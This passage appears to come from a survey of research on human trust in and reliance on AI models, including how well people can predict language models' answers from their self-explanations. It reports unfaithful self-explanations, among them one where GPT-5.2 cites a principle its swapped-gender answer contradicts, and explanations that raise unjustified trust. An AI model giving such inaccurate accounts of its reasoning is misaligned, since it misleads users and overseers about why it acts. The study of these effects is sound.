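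The weight of advice still treats good and bad advice alike. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure with two parts, both based on cases in which the user's first answer and the model's advice differ and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = (cases in which the user switched to the model's right answer) ÷ (cases in which the user was wrong at first and the model was right)

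relative self-reliance = (cases in which the user kept their own right answer) ÷ (cases in which the user was right at first and the model was wrong)

Suppose a user is right on 70 of 100 two-answer questions before seeing the model's answers, and the model is right on 80. Both are right on 56 questions, only the model is right on 24, only the user is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. If the user switches to the model's answer on 18 of the 24, relative AI reliance is 75%. If the user keeps the right answer on 7 of the 14, relative self-reliance is 50%. If the user also keeps every answer the model agrees with, the final score is 56 + 18 + 7 = 81, one more than the model's. A user who always followed the model would have 100% relative AI reliance and 0% relative self-reliance.

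Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance resemble JPT and JNT, but they measure what people did and exclude cases in which the user and model agreed from the start. A strong test of the justified trust score would measure whether people with high JPT and JNT on one set of cases also score high on both reliance measures on another set.

The four-cell measure in *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* does not need a first answer. In this measure, the published version of the method by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, users say whether they would use each output. Their answers fall into four groups, shown here for user B, assuming she would use any output she expects to be right.

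| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the output | 64 | 8 |
| Would not use it | 16 | 12 |

The 8 cases in the top right show overtrust, and the 16 in the bottom left show undertrust. The main summary score, F1, ignores the 12 wrong outputs that B rejected. Her F1 is 84%, lower than the 89% of user A, who accepts everything. The table doesn't record what happens after a user rejects an output, but if B correctly decides 90% of the 28 cases she rejected, she ends up with about nine more correct answers than A.

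The researchers tried the measure with two radiologists and an AI that looked for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each radiologist judged 80 images, of which the AI had classified 64 correctly. One radiologist accepted 7 of those 64 outputs, and the other accepted 1. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many wrong outputs they accepted. For the first radiologist, one table gives 2, but the published scores imply 14.

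The low acceptance rates also may not show how the radiologists would use the AI's diagnoses, because they had to accept or reject each diagnosis together with its saliency map. When asked follow-up questions, the first radiologist agreed with a diagnosis after rejecting it together with its map, so the map may have been the reason for the rejection.

### When trust, reliance and accuracy separate

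Recent experiments show that people can report more trust in an AI while making little use of it. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After practising on five mushrooms with explanations and feedback, participants classified 20 more. For each one, they could answer themselves or delegate the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They gained 15 points for a correct decision and lost 10 or 25 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

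Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions to the AI. They were wrong on 44.8% of the decisions they made themselves, while the AI was wrong on 19.7% of those they gave it. At these error rates, a person facing the larger penalty would lose about 3 points on average by deciding alone and gain about 7 by delegating. Participants found out after each decision whether it was correct, and nearly nine in ten had said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms.

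Their self-reported trust nevertheless rose by the end of the test. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues think this was because participants noticed that the AI made fewer mistakes. How much people delegated was still significantly linked to the trust they reported afterwards (p = 0.035). The experiment had no prediction test, but it shows that people can underuse a model even when they have reason to think it is better than they are.

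An explanation can also make people agree with a model more often without a clear gain in accuracy. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied models that identify concepts in an image and then use them to choose an output. In one experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves based on concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. Some participants could adjust the concepts with sliders and see whether the suggestion changed.

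On moves where people adjusted concepts, their choice matched the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time and its final suggestion 83.3% of the time. The researchers report that this increase in agreement was significant (p = 0.041), but people who made adjustments did not play significantly more accurately. The increase may not mean that people relied on the model more, because a player could have moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted to make.

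People made more accurate decisions when they could see the concepts but not adjust them than when they had no explanation. With the better of two models, accuracy was 91.0% with concepts and 84.6% without. With the weaker model, it was 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, in a test that looked only for an improvement). Explanations therefore sometimes help people make better decisions, but letting people adjust the concepts added no clear benefit in this experiment.

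The same researchers asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images with help from a model that was right on seven. The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6% of the images for which they adjusted concepts and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret the lower figure as better calibrated trust because it is closer to the model's 70% accuracy. But a user could agree with a model on 70% of cases and still accept many of its errors and reject many of its correct answers. The doctors' accuracy was nearly the same with adjustments (78.6%) as without (78.0%), so there is little sign that the lower agreement reflected better choices about when to follow the model.

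Explanations can also increase trust and reliance when neither is deserved. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man who graduated from law school would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. Most candidates in the data had passed, so the model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than one that always predicted a pass.

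Eighty-three people judged whether each of eight candidates would pass, after seeing the candidate's profile and the model's prediction. One group saw little more than that. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was accurate, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

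| Measure | Most information | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |

The group with the most information also reported more trust in the model than the group with the least. The explanation that led people to accept more errors would therefore have scored better on an agreement rate or a trust questionnaire. Correll and colleagues asked participants to describe how the model worked, but did not test whether they could predict its decisions. Three participants gave partly correct descriptions, and nobody gave a fully correct one. Anyone who had found the rule could have predicted every decision from a candidate's race and gender.

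## Can the same test be used for language models?

Most models in the experiments so far chose from a fixed list of outputs or produced a number. A language model writes text, and users can't be expected to predict a paragraph word for word. Researchers therefore have to ask only questions with short answers or decide which parts of a longer answer users must predict.

A language model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If it answers "yes" on 80% of runs and "no" on the rest, even a person who knows this can expect to predict only 80% of its answers correctly.

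A language model also writes its own explanation, whereas a classifier's saliency map usually comes from a separate method. The explanation may come before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought, or afterwards, as a post-hoc explanation. Either can be fluent without describing what determined the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, adds that they vary between runs and that asking for one can make the model's answers less accurate.

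### Inferring answers from an explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, designed a prediction test for such explanations. It measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to related questions. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes several related questions.
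3. People read the original question, answer and explanation, and infer how the model would answer each related question. The researchers drop any question for which the explanation implies no answer.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with what people inferred.

The test produces two scores:

precision = (questions on which people's inference matches the model's answer) ÷ (questions for which people could infer an answer)

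generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of those questions)

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The related questions are whether sparrows, owls, penguins and ostriches can fly, and whether salmon can swim. The explanation implies nothing about salmon, so that question is excluded. A reader would infer "yes" for all four birds. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and owls but "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is 50%. The explanation misled the reader about penguins and ostriches, even though all four of the model's answers are true.

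One way to calculate similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". The sparrow and owl questions share one word ("fly") out of three. The same is true of every other pair, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. An explanation that applied to more varied questions would score higher.

Chen and colleagues gave people the test using yes/no questions that require several facts to answer. People's inferences matched GPT-4's answers 81.1% of the time with chain-of-thought explanations and 83.9% with post-hoc ones. For GPT-3.5, an older model, both figures were about 77%. This match rate, called precision, had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation, so asking users whether an explanation sounds right would not show whether it helps them predict the model.

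These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The participants also had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, whereas an ordinary user might doubt it. The figures also leave out about 41% of the related questions, although a user who asked one of them would still have some expectation about the answer.

### More confidence, but little more accuracy

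Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison with predictions made without an explanation. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. They rated their confidence each time.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
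|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but not clearly more accurate. Accuracy rose by two points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.6 points for two independent rounds of about 700 predictions each, if the rounds can be treated as independent. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

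The choice of follow-up questions affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the follow-up changed only a quantity word, for example from "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original question. A score from this kind of test therefore means little without a description of the questions.

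Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger predictor and 31 for the weaker one, averaged over explanations from three models. The predictors could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen between two answers at random.

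Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But their task was to work out what an explanation implies, which depends less on people's own expectations about the model. A language model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for people in that task but a poor one for measuring what users expect.

### When another model makes the predictions

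Several recent studies have no human participants. Like the SimEvals described earlier, they can show whether an explanation contains useful information, but not whether people would use it or trust the model more.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each task had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In most tasks, the follow-up case differed from the original in at most two details. Five language models predicted the answers with and without the explanations. The researchers then calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved, which they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

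NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, NSG is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. In the experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

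Mayne and colleagues also estimated how much variation between runs limits the score. They asked two of the models the same questions many times, then calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always chooses the model's most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal predictor would score 77.8%, while the actual predictors scored 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Variation therefore explains only a minority of the failures.

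Explanations from other models provided much of the benefit. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5), NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This small drop is some evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, although *From Plausible to Actionable* describes genuine introspection as unlikely.

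Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in a reading-comprehension task, where GPT-5 mini predicted the answers of three small models. The models' chain-of-thought explanations increased GPT-5 mini's exact matches by 18 to 24 points, but their post-hoc explanations added only about 3 to 4. Chain-of-thought explanations from one of the models, Llama 3, also helped GPT-5 mini predict the other two, by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, such as that it did not contain the answer. Fault-lines may have helped people in *CX-ToM* similarly, by teaching them the names of dog breeds.

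### Longer answers

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer text. They split an explanation into separate points and check how many appear in the model's next output. For example, a model might explain that a news summary should include the main event, a quotation and a statistic. If a new article contains all three but the model's summary of it includes only the first two, precision is 67%. An incomplete match therefore receives partial credit, as it does in the scores for game-playing programs.

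For GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 81% to 89% on news summaries but 51% to 59% on medical suggestions. The medical figures are less reliable because a language model split up the explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news. In a larger trial, where GPT-4 Turbo did the checking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% to 93% on news and 48% to 66% on medical suggestions.

In the smaller trial, people checked the outputs but did not predict them. The scores therefore measure how closely a model follows its explanation, not how well users can anticipate its answers. They also lack a baseline for what people would expect without an explanation, and most readers would already expect a news summary to mention the main event.

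### Will the answer be right?

Users don't have to predict a model's exact wording if they predict only whether its answer will be correct. JPT and JNT require this same expectation. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

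For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would change it, and used that model to evaluate several language models on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but could do worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident in them after seeing a few answers.

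In one of the paper's examples, a better model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. The same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics. If the user asks it equal numbers of questions on the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

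The survey did not name any models, so it can't show how well people know a particular one. The comparison of larger and smaller models uses simulated choices rather than observed ones.

Other experiments show how explanations affect people's confidence, though they are not strictly prediction tests because people see the answer before they judge it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and how well people and the model can each tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

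In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The share of right answers they accepted is equivalent to JPT, and the share of wrong answers they rejected is equivalent to JNT.

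| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 46% | 106% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 42% | 116% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 121% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 49% | 115% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 46% | 121% |

The full reasoning and the two-sided arguments have the same sum, but people rejected more wrong answers only with the two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which left acceptance of wrong answers at 54%, though the one-sided argument raised it to 58%. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, and none of the differences in rejecting wrong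 answers can be clearly distinguished from chance.

### Expecting a model to choose as people do

Some questions have no right answer, such as how much money to put into a risky investment. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants' predictions also followed their own choices, much as Yang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. Participants with more experience of generative AI were not noticeably better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

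He and colleagues describe these expectations with a formula:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of the AI's difference from the average person they anticipate. Someone with accurate expectations has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. Suppose the average person would invest $40 and the AI would invest $80. If someone with a ρ of 0.5 and an r of 0.25 would invest $60, they predict that the AI will invest 30 + 20 + 10 = $60. The AI seems to them to share their preferences exactly, so they think letting it decide is safer than it is.

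In the researchers' theoretical model, such errors can lead people to delegate too many decisions to an AI. This is a possible link between prediction and reliance, but the researchers derived it mathematically and did not measure how often people delegated.

None of the results above relates how well a person predicts a language model to how much that person trusts or relies on it. Palod and colleagues collected trust ratings, but their main results don't compare these with how well people judged the answers. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers.
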